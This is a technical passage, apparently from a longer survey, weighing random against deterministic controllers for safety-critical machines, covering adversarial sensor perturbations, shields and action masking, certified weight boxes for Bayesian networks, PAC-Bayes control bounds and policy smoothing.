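An opponent may not be able to move anything in the physical world and may still be able to mislead the sensors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the controller some state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of states that could pass for it, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The controller acts on $\hat s$, but the plant continues from $s$. The adversary can represent a real attacker or just the worst possible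 sensor error. For a given policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the worst adversary is

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The minimum comes before the sum over actions, so the adversary has to choose the false observation before the controller draws its action. In this setting, that order favours the random controller.

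Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The policy that is best with honest sensors gets no reward under attack, because the adversary can always show it a false state that leads it to choose the wrong action. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state ignores its observations, so false ones cannot mislead it, and none of the eight deterministic policies does better. The example also shows that there may be no best policy, even among random ones, because doing better from one starting state can mean doing worse from another.

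This is a weaker argument for random controllers than it seems. A controller that ignores its sensors is hardly safe, and the result covers only policies that choose actions from the current observation alone. A deterministic controller with a memory could detect that its reported position had jumped ten metres in a tenth of a second, when a car at 30 metres per second covers three. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the adversary can do little damage if the policy behaves almost the same in the true state and in every state the adversary could report in its place. A deterministic controller that takes the same action throughout each such set of states loses nothing to the adversary, although in some states no single action may be good enough for the whole set.

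Attackers may also get more than one attempt, and then randomness can work against the defender. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 2 per cent, this probability reaches 64 per cent after 50 attempts. A deterministic system that fails on 2 per cent of inputs always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an unsuccessful one.

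Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, confirmed this effect for an image classifier that defends itself by adding random noise to its input and taking a majority vote over the noisy copies. They then made this defence and two others deterministic by fixing the noise in advance, and tested them against attackers who knew everything about the system. Two of the three were about as robust as before. The third classified 67 per cent of attacked images correctly, against 88 per cent for the random original, but switching between two fixed noise patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and switching between three removed the difference. So most of the protection came from other parts of the defences, such as the voting or the step that cleans up the image, rather than from unpredictability. They also argue that randomness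 makes a defence harder to evaluate, whereas testers can search a deterministic one systematically for failures around a given input.

Their experiments are on classifiers, and the conclusion does not apply to every controller. An intruder who can return to the two gates five nights in a row has an 87 per cent chance of getting past the random patrol at least once, and a 97 per cent chance against a robot that always watches gate B. Repeated attempts remove most of the benefit of randomness here, but the random patrol is still better. Anyone can see the fixed patrol's weakness and use it every night, whereas an attacker has to search for the few inputs on which a good deterministic classifier fails.

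### When nobody knows the probabilities

Random choices can help even without an opponent, if the decision maker does not know the probabilities and wants to do well in the worst case. Engineers in this position often define a set of plausible probability distributions, called an ambiguity set, and judge each option by how it performs under the worst distribution in the set.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing a dollar if the ball has that colour and winning a dollar otherwise. If the player always names red, the worst case is an urn full of red balls, which guarantees a loss. The same is true of blue. But if the player names red with probability $p$, the worst-case average is $-2\,|p - \tfrac12|$ dollars, so choosing the colour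 by flipping a fair coin raises it from −1 to 0. In a less artificial example, a manager must pick one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. The best single project is worth $0.50 million in the worst case, while the best random choice, which is among three of the projects, is worth $1.48 million.

Delage and colleagues prove that, for every ambiguity-averse measure of risk that meets a mild continuity condition, some problem exists in which a random choice is strictly better than every fixed one. When the probabilities are known, however, random choices bring no benefit under most common measures, and they can do harm. Suppose one plan always causes a loss of 1, while another causes a loss of 2 a quarter of the time and no loss otherwise. The average loss over the worst half of outcomes is 1 for both plans. Tossing a coin to choose between them raises that average to 1.25,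 because the worst half now combines the second plan's losses of 2 with the first plan's losses of 1 and no longer includes any outcomes without a loss.

Whether the benefit in the urn game is real is disputed, because the coin toss does not change what is in the urn. A player whose coin comes up red is now betting on red, the same bet that looked so bad in the worst case. Delage and colleagues discuss a related problem. Someone who has seen the draw may have good reason to ignore it and take the best fixed option instead. They suggest committing in advance, for example by handing the decision to a third party. A machine can easily follow its draw, but an investigator examining a crash afterwards is in the same position as the player after the toss, and will ask whether the car's action was reasonable given what the car could have known.

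Many control problems give no reason to choose actions at random. Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, treat control under ambiguity as a game in which, at every step, the controller picks an action and nature picks a distribution from the ambiguity set. Under some continuity and convexity conditions, they prove that a deterministic policy is optimal if and only if the game has a saddle point at every step and in every state. A saddle point is an action and a distribution such that neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. The two-gate game has no saddle point, because if the robot watches B, the intruder prefers A, but then the robot would prefer A, so the intruder would prefer B, and so on.

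Shapiro and Li show that saddle points do exist when the plant is linear and both the costs and the set of allowed actions are convex, as when the actions form an interval. The controller can then replace a random action with its average without raising the expected cost under any distribution. Keeping a car in its lane is roughly this kind of problem, if the cost is the squared distance from the centre. The car may as well go straight instead of steering randomly a little to the left or right. Avoiding an obstacle is not this kind of problem, because swerving left and swerving right may both work while their average leads straight into the obstacle.

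Where the conditions fail, the gain from random choices varies widely. Sadana and Delage studied an agency that blocks routes in a network to reduce smuggling. In their model the smugglers can see which routes are closed before they move, so the agency cannot surprise them and gains from random choices only because it is unsure how much each route can carry. A fixed plan was often optimal. When a random plan was better, it reduced the agency's worst-case risk by 4 per cent on average and did better on new data by as much as 19 per cent on average. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, found that random pricing could raise worst-case revenue by up to 92 per cent on data from real grocery shops. It is unclear whether controlling a physical machine with random actions would produce gains of either size.

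Guan and Mišić also suggest a way to get the benefit without random draws during operation. If the best solution uses three sets of prices with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a chain with 50 regions can assign them to 10, 15 and 25 regions. A car maker that could not decide between two emergency manoeuvres might likewise install one in half of its cars and the other in the rest. Every car would be deterministic, and engineers could verify the two versions separately. If an error in the maker's model of the road caused one manoeuvre to fail, only half of the fleet would be affected.

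### Sensors that cannot tell two places apart

Imagine a robot in a smoke-filled corridor. The exit is one step to its right with 80 per cent probability and otherwise one step to its left, and its sensors give the same reading in both cases. If it goes the wrong way, it hits a wall and stays where it was. The robot has no memory, so it reacts only to the current reading.

A deterministic robot of this type always goes the same way. If it always goes right, it gets out immediately in 80 per cent of cases and never in the other 20. A robot that goes right with probability $q$ always gets out eventually, after an average of

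$$\frac{0.8}{q} + \frac{0.2}{1-q}$$

attempts. Eysenbach and Levine, whose own example is a cookie hidden in one of two jars, show that the best probabilities in problems like this are proportional to the square roots of the likelihoods. The square root of 0.8 is twice that of 0.2, so the robot should go right two thirds of the time, and it then needs 1.8 attempts on average. Going right 80 per cent of the time, which might seem the natural choice, takes 2 attempts on average, no better than a fair coin.

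A robot with one bit of memory does better than any of these. If it goes right first, and left if that fails, it needs 1.2 attempts on average and never more than two. The best memoryless robot is still in the corridor after five attempts in about 3 per cent of cases, and no deadline is long enough to guarantee that it gets out.

In a building with many similar corridors, however, the robot might have to remember a long series of turns, and a neural network that stores such a history is harder to verify than one that only reacts to the latest reading. A robot could also lose its memory in a power cut. Random actions are therefore a reasonable fallback for very simple machines, or for a controller that has no other options left. But a machine that can hurt people will usually have room for a few bits of memory, and each added bit at most doubles the number of states that the proof has to cover.

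### Identical robots

Two identical robots arrive at the same moment on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. They run the same deterministic program and see the same thing, so they take the same action at every step and remain in matching states. Either both go and collide, or both wait forever.

If each robot instead goes with probability $p$ in each round, sooner or later one will go while the other waits, unless they collide first. The chance that they get through without a collision is

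$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2p(1-p) + p^2} = \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

With $p$ at one half, the robots avoid a collision in only 67 per cent of encounters. With $p$ at 0.1 this rises to about 95 per cent, but the robots take an average of five rounds to settle who goes first. At 0.01 they take about 50 rounds and still collide once in 200 encounters. Randomness therefore gets the robots moving again but causes some collisions. If the robots can stop in time when they see each other start, a failed round causes only a short delay. A fair coin then works well, and settles the matter in two rounds on average.

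A fixed priority rule does even better. If the robot with the lower serial number always goes first, they need one round and never collide. McMahan mentions coordination between several machines as a strength of deterministic policies, which makes sense because each machine can predict what the others will do.

However, the rule must distinguish the robots in every situation. "Give way to the right" works for two cars at a junction but fails when four arrive at once from four directions, because each has to wait for another. Serial numbers avoid this if each is unique and the robots can read each other's. The manufacturer could even assign the numbers at random, as long as it checks for duplicates before the robots leave the factory.

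## The case for keeping randomness inside a verified safe set

Engineers can resolve much of the dispute by first proving that a set of actions is safe and then letting the controller choose randomly from that set. The controller can then no longer take the rare dangerous action that rules out a guarantee that always holds, and it keeps whatever benefit randomness brings among the remaining actions.

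The exact claim starts from a set of states $I$ that contains every allowed start and no unsafe state. In each state $x$, call an action safe if it keeps the system in $I$ under any possible plant noise:

$$A(x) = \{\, u : f(x,u,w) \in I \ \text{ for every } w \in W \,\}$$

If every state in $I$ has at least one safe action, and the controller draws only safe actions, then every run that starts in $I$ stays in $I$ forever. The proof is by induction, since each safe action leads from a state in $I$ to a state in $I$. It doesn't depend on the probabilities of the actions, so the controller can draw uniformly, strongly favour one action or change its probabilities during training. The guarantee would hold even if an attacker chose among the safe actions. The proof also doesn't require analysing the neural network, so the network can be of any size.

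The car-following example shows what such a set looks like. Suppose the car is closing at 20 metres per second, can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and chooses its braking ten times a second. With a gap of 27 metres, it can safely coast or brake at any rate. At 26 metres it has to brake at about 4 or more, and at 25 metres only full braking is safe. So at 26 metres, a controller that draws its braking uniformly between 4 and 8 has the same sure guarantee as one that always brakes at 6.

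Because the set changes with the state, it can also waste less safety margin than the fixed cut-off on the noise in the lane example. It allows large draws in the middle of the lane and, near the edge, only draws that steer inwards. But the set gives no reason to prefer a random controller, since a deterministic one restricted to the same set is just as safe.

### Shields, masks and projection

The component that enforces the set is usually called a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state, and requires it to leave the controller's choice unchanged whenever that choice is allowed. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways of handling disallowed actions: replacement, projection and masking.

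If the car at 26 metres has a Gaussian controller with mean braking 5 and standard deviation 1, about 16 per cent of its draws fall below 4 and are unsafe. Replacement swaps each of these draws for a safe action, such as full braking or a new uniform draw from the safe set. Projection moves each one to the nearest safe action, so in those cases the car brakes at almost exactly 4, the weakest braking that is still safe. This takes the car to the edge of $I$, where it has to brake fully at the next step.

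Masking keeps the controller from drawing an unsafe action in the first place. With a short list of actions, it sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a' \in A(x)} \pi(a' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(x)$$

If the softmax controller from the earlier example is in a state where coasting is safe but accelerating is not, masking removes the 0.24 per cent chance of accelerating and raises the chance of braking from 98.0 to 98.2 per cent. This barely changes the controller's behaviour, but it removes the action that made a proof impossible. The equivalent for a continuous action is truncation, which cuts off the part of the distribution outside the safe set and scales up the rest.

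Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The protected controllers never violated the safety constraints, while the unprotected ones still did after their performance had stopped improving. Of the three methods, replacement earned the most reward on average.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a different ranking on an obstacle-avoidance task. Replacement scored −60 on average, while three kinds of mask scored −20, −14 and 19, although scores varied by about 20 between runs. On two drone tasks, the methods scored almost the same. The safe set covered an average of 70 per cent of the possible actions in the obstacle task, but only 28 and 25 per cent in the drone tasks, so masking may have an advantage only when the safe set is fairly large.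 All of these methods give the same guarantee, so engineers can choose between them on performance.

### Drawing from an awkward set

Truncation is easy when the action is a single number. If $F$ is the distribution's cumulative probability function and the safe actions run from $l$ to $u$, the controller draws a uniform number $y$ between 0 and 1 and takes the action

$$F^{-1}\big(F(l) + y\,(F(u) - F(l))\big)$$

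For several independent numbers, each with its own fixed limits, it does this for each one separately. But safe sets often have more complicated shapes. In Stolz and colleagues' two-dimensional drone, the sum of the two thrusts makes the drone climb and the difference makes it rotate, so the safe range for one thrust depends on the other. When the researchers tried to describe the safe set with separate limits for each thrust, they often found no solution.

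A controller could instead draw repeatedly until an action lands in the set. This takes $1/Z$ draws on average, where $Z$ is the probability that a single draw lands in the set, but there is no upper limit, so a controller that acts ten times a second may not find a safe action in time. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* notes that checking even one draw requires solving an optimisation problem, because its controller plans several steps ahead. Giving each action a softmax probability based on its planned cost does not avoid this problem, because standard sampling methods then need many such solutions for every action they produce.

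The paper's remedy is to add the randomness to the planning problem itself. Normally the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost $\Phi$ among those that meet the safety constraints. The random version draws a vector $d$ and solves

$$\min_{u}\ \Phi(x,u) + d^{\top}u_0 \quad \text{subject to the same safety constraints}$$

where $u_0$ is the first action of the plan. Every solution meets the constraints whatever the value of $d$, so each safe random action takes only one optimisation. But many values of $d$ lead to the same point on the boundary of the safe set, and probability piles up there just as it does with projection. The training method needs a smooth probability density, so the paper replaces the hard boundary with a penalty that rises steeply as the plan approaches it. This pushes the piled-up probability back into the interior.

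Other researchers have kept the truncated distribution and looked for faster ways to sample from it. Stolz and colleagues used a random walk that never leaves the safe set. It takes $N^3$ steps to sample an action made up of $N$ numbers, or 216 steps for a simulated walking robot with six joints. This made the computation about 170 times slower than without a mask, and they left the method out of the walking robot experiment. A simpler mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to the room available in that direction, made the computation only 2.7 times slower. It is equally safe, but it produces a squeezed version of the original distribution instead of a truncated one.

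In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) combine the two sampling methods. The controller tries a limited number of ordinary draws and starts the random walk only if all of them fail. They also show that training suffers badly if the algorithm truncates the actions but still uses the probabilities of the untruncated distribution.

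### Certified boxes of network weights

For a Bayesian neural network controller, engineers can restrict the weights instead of the actions. Lechner and colleagues do this with a box that allows each weight $w_i$ to differ from its mean $\mu_i$ by at most $\epsilon$:

$$W_\epsilon = \prod_i\, [\mu_i - \epsilon,\ \mu_i + \epsilon]$$

To find an invariant set that holds for all weights in the box, they train a second, deterministic network $g$. The candidate set is all states where $g(x) \ge 0$. They first train $g$ on states labelled safe or unsafe, partly by simulating runs from those states.

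A solver then searches for a mistake in the candidate. A mistake can be a starting state outside the set, an unsafe state inside it, or a state inside it from which some weights in the box lead out of the set. If the solver finds one, the procedure adds it to the training examples, retrains $g$ and searches again. The solver works on equations that cover all states and all weights in the box, so when it reports that no mistake exists, the proof is complete. The procedure then tries a larger $\epsilon$, starting from the network that has just succeeded.

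Multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs would make the equations very hard to solve. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by using neurons whose output $z$ is never negative. A weight within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_i$ then contributes between $(\mu_i - \epsilon)z$ and $(\mu_i + \epsilon)z$ to the next neuron, and both limits are linear in $z$. The only other complication is that each neuron can be on or off. A standard type of solver handles this with yes-or-no variables, as long as the plant's equations are piecewise linear.

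They tried the method on three tasks: keeping an unstable linear system near its target, keeping a pendulum upright, and avoiding an approaching intruder. For each task they trained one controller with random weights in every layer and one with fixed weights in the first layer. The table gives the largest boxes they certified in their best configuration, measured in standard deviations of the weights.

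| Task | Random weights | Certified half-width | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | after first layer | 2 | 760 |
| Linear system | all layers | 0.5 | 96 |
| Pendulum | after first layer | 2 | 40 |
| Pendulum | all layers | 1.5 | 877 |
| Collision avoidance | after first layer | 2 | 154 |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | 1.5 | 225 |

Without retraining on the solver's counterexamples, only one of the six controllers could be certified, and only to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither collision-avoidance controller passed without simulated examples.

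These guarantees hold with certainty for unlimited time, whether the controller draws new weights at every step or once per run. But the networks are tiny, with 16 hidden neurons and 65 to 115 weights, and the plants have no noise. Lechner and colleagues leave noisy plants to future work. They also call the box a somewhat restrictive shape. The proof has to cover the case where every weight is at the worst end of its interval at once, which almost never happens in real draws, so a box can fail the test even though nearly all the combinations of weights in it are safe.

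The same box can keep a controller safe while it learns. Lechner and colleagues' algorithm starts with a safe controller, finds a safe $\epsilon$, and collects experience using weights from the box. It then adjusts the means to earn more reward. If a mean leaves its old interval, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest end. The new means therefore lie in the old box, so a network that uses them as its weights is already certified. A new box around those means is not certified, so the algorithm must find a new $\epsilon$ before the controller can draw weights again. Lechner and colleagues sketch this algorithm but do not test it. If every certification took as long as those in the table, a thousand updates would take between 11 hours and 10 days, although reusing the previous invariant set might shorten this.

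### What truncation does to the weights

Cutting a Gaussian distribution off at $c$ standard deviations on each side leaves a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{2\Phi(c) - 1}}$$

of its standard deviation, where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ here is its cumulative probability. At 2 standard deviations each weight keeps about 88 per cent of its spread, at 1.5 about 74 per cent, and at 0.5 only about 28 per cent.

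Even the wide box excludes nearly all the weight sets that the original controller would have drawn. A single weight lands within 2 standard deviations of its mean 95.4 per cent of the time, but 100 independent weights all do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Redrawing the whole set until every weight fits would take about 105 attempts on average. For the collision-avoidance controller with 115 random weights and a half-width of 1.5 standard deviations, it would take about 15 million.

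If a controller's weights are independent, it can redraw each one separately until it falls inside its own interval. This gives the same distribution as redrawing all the weights together until every one fits, and it takes fewer than three attempts per weight on average, even at a half-width of 0.5. The method does not work for correlated weights, because redrawing one alone would change how it varies with the others.

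Whether the lost spread matters depends on what the randomness was for. A controller that varies its weights to try new behaviour can probably manage with 88 per cent of the original spread. In a Bayesian network, the spread is meant to represent the uncertainty about each weight given the data, but the width of the box depends on what the solver could prove. At a half-width of 0.5, the sampled weights understate that uncertainty by a factor of about three and a half. If sampling weights does make a controller cautious, which is disputed, this could remove much of that caution.

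### Shields for policies that generate whole movements

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions like those in human demonstrations. Their output is random, and their networks are often far too large for a method like Lechner and colleagues'. A shield avoids the size problem because it does not need to analyse the network, but it can stop the robot from doing its job.

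Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this on three simulated tasks for a robot arm, with an object moving on the table. Without protection, the policy was unsafe but completed 91 per cent of the tasks. With a conventional filter, which changes each action only as much as safety requires, it completed 4 per cent. They attribute the drop to the filter pushing the arm off its intended path and into positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the policy behaves unpredictably.

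Their own filter changes only the arm's speed along its path. It always keeps a verified stopping movement ready, and checks up to a thousand times a second whether the arm can continue and still stop safely. If it cannot, the arm brakes. They also gave the policy no direct information about speed, so that slowing down would not present it with an unfamiliar situation. The policy then completed 69 to 72 per cent of the tasks, depending on whether the safety rule allowed gentle contact. Most of the loss was on the hardest task, where success fell from 74 per cent to at most 38 per cent.

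This is good evidence that a shield can work with a large random policy, but the shield relies on a stationary arm usually being harmless. A drone cannot safely stop its motors. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) handles such systems by assuming a backup controller that can always return the system to a set where it can stay safe. Before using an action from the diffusion model, the method simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately afterwards. The method still requires someone to design that backup controller and prove that it works.

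Another approach builds the constraints into the refinement itself. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes SafeDiffuser, which steers each refinement step so that the finished movement lies in a safe set. Römer and colleagues object that such methods still change the policy's behaviour, and that the computation they require limits them to small systems or to planning in advance.

### What it takes to verify the set

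Marzari and colleagues write that shields and certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". An engineer who shields a controller no longer has to prove anything about the network, but has to find the set $I$ and show that every state in it has a safe action. For the car, this took one formula for the braking distance. Krasowski and colleagues report that one of the most general methods for computing such sets becomes impractical above four state variables. Their drone has six, even though it can move only in a vertical plane. Faster methods restrict the shape of the set and may exclude many safe actions.

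The plant model must also include everything the real plant might do. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement here, for example by not counting collisions that another road user makes unavoidable. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* states that if the model comes from data, any finite amount of data leaves some chance that the real plant will do something outside the model. If Gaussian plant noise can push the system any distance, $A(x)$ is empty for any bounded $I$.

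Shields can still give a probabilistic guarantee in these cases. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces exact transition probabilities with ranges, and proves that its shield allows exactly the policies that meet the safety threshold under the worst probabilities in those ranges. When the ranges come from data, the guarantee holds with high confidence. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent on the risk of slipping into lava in a simulated grid world. The shielded controllers had few accidents in training, while the unshielded one kept having them throughout.

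With a limit on risk, however, not every distribution over the allowed actions is safe. For example, a shield might allow an action if the risk is at most 1 per cent, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible from then on. A controller could take a new 1 per cent risk at every step without breaking this rule, but the risk would build up over the run, as with any guarantee stated for each step. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by making the remaining risk budget part of the state. Its shield adjusts the controller's probabilities so that expected cost stays within the budget. The guarantee covers only expected cost, and during training it is only as good as the learned estimate of future costs.

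Even a perfectly verified safe set allows little randomness near danger. Between 27 and 25 metres, the car's safe set shrinks from the full braking range to a single action. When a drone dodges at random to escape a pursuer, its shield may allow only one direction near a wall, and a pursuer who knows this can drive the drone there. For the two identical robots at the doorway, waiting is the only safe action if each robot's shield has to account for the other starting to move and neither could stop in time. The shields prevent a collision, but they also remove the random choice that would eventually have let one robot through.

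## The case that randomness can make a guarantee possible

Unlike shields, some guarantees rely on randomness. They compare the probability distribution the controller will face or produce in use with a reference distribution the engineer already knows something about. If the two overlap enough, a fact about the reference also holds, in a weaker form, for the distribution in use. A deterministic controller puts all its probability on a single choice, which often leaves too little overlap for a useful bound.

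Researchers have applied this idea to robots in unfamiliar places, to controllers whose sensors an attacker can tamper with, and to planners that pursue a flawed goal.

### PAC-Bayes control

A robot that has crossed 100 simulated obstacle fields without trouble may still do badly in the next one, because training may have fitted it too closely to those 100. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) gives a bound on the robot's average cost in new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

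The engineer first chooses a distribution $P_0$ over controllers, called the prior, without looking at the training environments. After running controllers in $N$ of these environments, the engineer chooses a second distribution $P$, the posterior, which may depend on the results in any way. The robot then draws its controller from $P$. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

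$$J(P) \le \hat J(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $J(P)$ is the average cost in new environments and $\hat J(P)$ is the average cost in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the average of $\ln(P/P_0)$ over draws from $P$. It is zero if $P$ and $P_0$ are the same, and it grows as $P$ concentrates on controllers that have little probability under the prior $P_0$.

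Suppose there are 50 controllers and the prior gives them equal weight. A posterior spread evenly over the best ten has a divergence from the prior of $\ln 5$, or 1.6. With 100 environments and 99 per cent confidence, the square-root term adds 0.21 to the training cost. A posterior that always picks the single best controller has a divergence of $\ln 50$, or 3.9, and the term adds 0.24. So when the list of controllers is short, the engineer can choose a deterministic one and lose very little of the guarantee.

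With continuous weights, however, the formula gives a guarantee only because the controller is random. Suppose the prior gives each weight a bell curve, and training narrows each curve to a tenth of its width without moving it. The divergence is then about 1.8 per weight. Narrowing the curves further raises the divergence, and for fixed weights it is infinite, so the formula gives no bound.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground robot that had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders for five seconds, with each run scored 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With 50 controllers and 100 training environments, a tighter version of the formula bounded the collision rate at 17.8 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The robot collided in about 8.7 per cent of 100,000 new environments. With 10,000 training environments, the bound fell to 9.6 per cent and the measured rate was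 8.3 per cent. For controllers with ten continuous weights, rather than a set of 50 controllers, training on 100 environments gave a bound of 22.4 per cent and a measured rate of about 7.5 per cent.

This is an expected-cost guarantee. Because a collision is assigned a cost of 1, the guarantee also limits the probability of a collision, but only on average over environments and draws. The robot could crash every time in one kind of environment and still meet the bound.

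The new environments must also come from the same distribution as the training ones, so a car trained on dry roads has no guarantee in snow. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to distributions within a stated divergence of the original, but someone still has to justify that limit. In their test, the obstacles tended to be larger than in training, and 5,000 environments gave a bound of 19.7 per cent, compared with a measured 8.2 per cent.

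The upper limit on cost causes trouble when the cost measures something other than whether the robot collides. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) points out that the worst controller in the set determines this limit, no matter how rarely the robot would use it. Engineers can cap the cost, but the cap takes tedious tuning, and the bound then barely distinguishes between costs near the cap.

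### From a distribution to one fixed controller

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic controllers may be preferable where safety is critical, but leave converting randomized controllers into deterministic ones to future work. Leblanc and Germain (2025) explain in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that such a conversion is difficult because the classical PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over random draws, not any single draw.

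One solution is to draw a controller once and keep it. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, prove bounds for a single drawn classifier. They calculate that with 5,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the extra terms add only about 0.002 to one form of the bound. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a bound of this type for controllers. For a controller $\theta$ drawn from $P$, and any number $\lambda > 0$ fixed beforehand,

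$$J(\theta) \le \hat J(\theta) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{P(\theta)}{P_0(\theta)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{8N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data and the draw together. The deployed machine is then deterministic, and engineers can test and verify it like any other. The only random step took place before it left the factory.

Boroujeni and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to pass through a narrow gap together, using 32 training runs. Controllers trained only to minimise training loss had collision rates of about 5 per cent on new runs, compared with 0.65 to 0.91 per cent for those from the PAC-Bayes method. Most of this improvement did not require a distribution over controllers. One version approximated the posterior with a single controller, so the prior did little more than penalise large weights, and its collision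 rate was 0.9 per cent.

The bounds were weak. With 32 runs, 90 per cent confidence and the recommended $\lambda$, the terms that do not involve the prior added 0.19 to a cost of about 0.08. With the original prior, the bound exceeded 1 for up to 128 runs, so it was useless, because the cost cannot exceed 1. Using part of the data to build a better prior brought the bound below 1 even with four runs.

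Rounding the weights also avoids the infinite divergence. If each weight can take only eight values and the prior makes them equally likely, a fixed controller has a divergence of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, per weight. This is only slightly more than the 1.8 for the narrowed bell curves, although such coarse rounding may make the controller worse.

Classifiers can also be combined by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the classifiers (by weight) are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice their average error rate. Leblanc and Germain derive tighter versions of this result. But the argument fails for controllers, because voting at every step can produce a run that none of the controllers would have produced alone. Suppose a motor overheats if it runs at full power on three stretches of road in a row. Each of three controllers eases off on a different stretch and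 uses full power on the other two, so none of them overheats the motor. But on every stretch, two of the three vote for full power, so the majority vote always overheats it.

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to test a fixed controller in new environments. If it fails in 9 out of 100, the standard binomial formula puts its failure rate below about 18 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, which is practically the same as the 17.8 per cent that Majumdar and colleagues obtained. PAC-Bayes removes the need for the second set of 100 environments, because it uses the same data for training and for the guarantee. This matters when environments are hard to collect, but it does not show that randomness makes the guarantee possible.

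### Policy smoothing

Randomness does more when an attacker can falsify what the controller observes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the network receives it. They measure an attack by its total size $B$, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes the attacker makes during a run. If the noisy controller succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack of size at most $B$ it succeeds with probability at least

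$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For a controller that normally succeeds 99 per cent of the time, this gives 91 per cent when $B$ equals $\sigma$, 63 per cent when it is twice $\sigma$ and 25 per cent when it is three times $\sigma$.

With a single observation, the network's input follows a bell curve around the true value, and the attack shifts that curve by $B$. The two curves overlap, so inputs that are very likely without the attack cannot become very unlikely with it. Over many steps, the attacker can react to what the controller does, and the inputs no longer follow a simple shifted curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that even then, no attack can do more harm than one using its whole budget on one number in the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the success rate falls exactly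 to the bound, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

A deterministic network has no comparable bound unless someone analyses it. For example, a car that brakes at gaps below 26 metres and otherwise coasts will switch from braking to coasting if an attacker raises a reading of 25.99 metres by two centimetres. Smoothing works for any network, whatever its size.

The same formula bounds the expected return. For returns that are never negative,

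$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \int_0^\infty \Pr(R > x)\,dx$$

so the engineer can apply the certificate to the probability of exceeding each threshold $x$ and add up the results. These probabilities come from simulated runs without an attack. By the formula in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), 10,000 runs give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The result is an expected-return guarantee, or a probabilistic one if the return is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.

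In Kumar and colleagues' tests on balancing a pole and playing a single point of the video game Pong, the average score guaranteed under any attack was higher than the score an undefended controller achieved when actually attacked. This shows that the certificates are useful, but the comparison favors them because the undefended controllers had no training against attacks.

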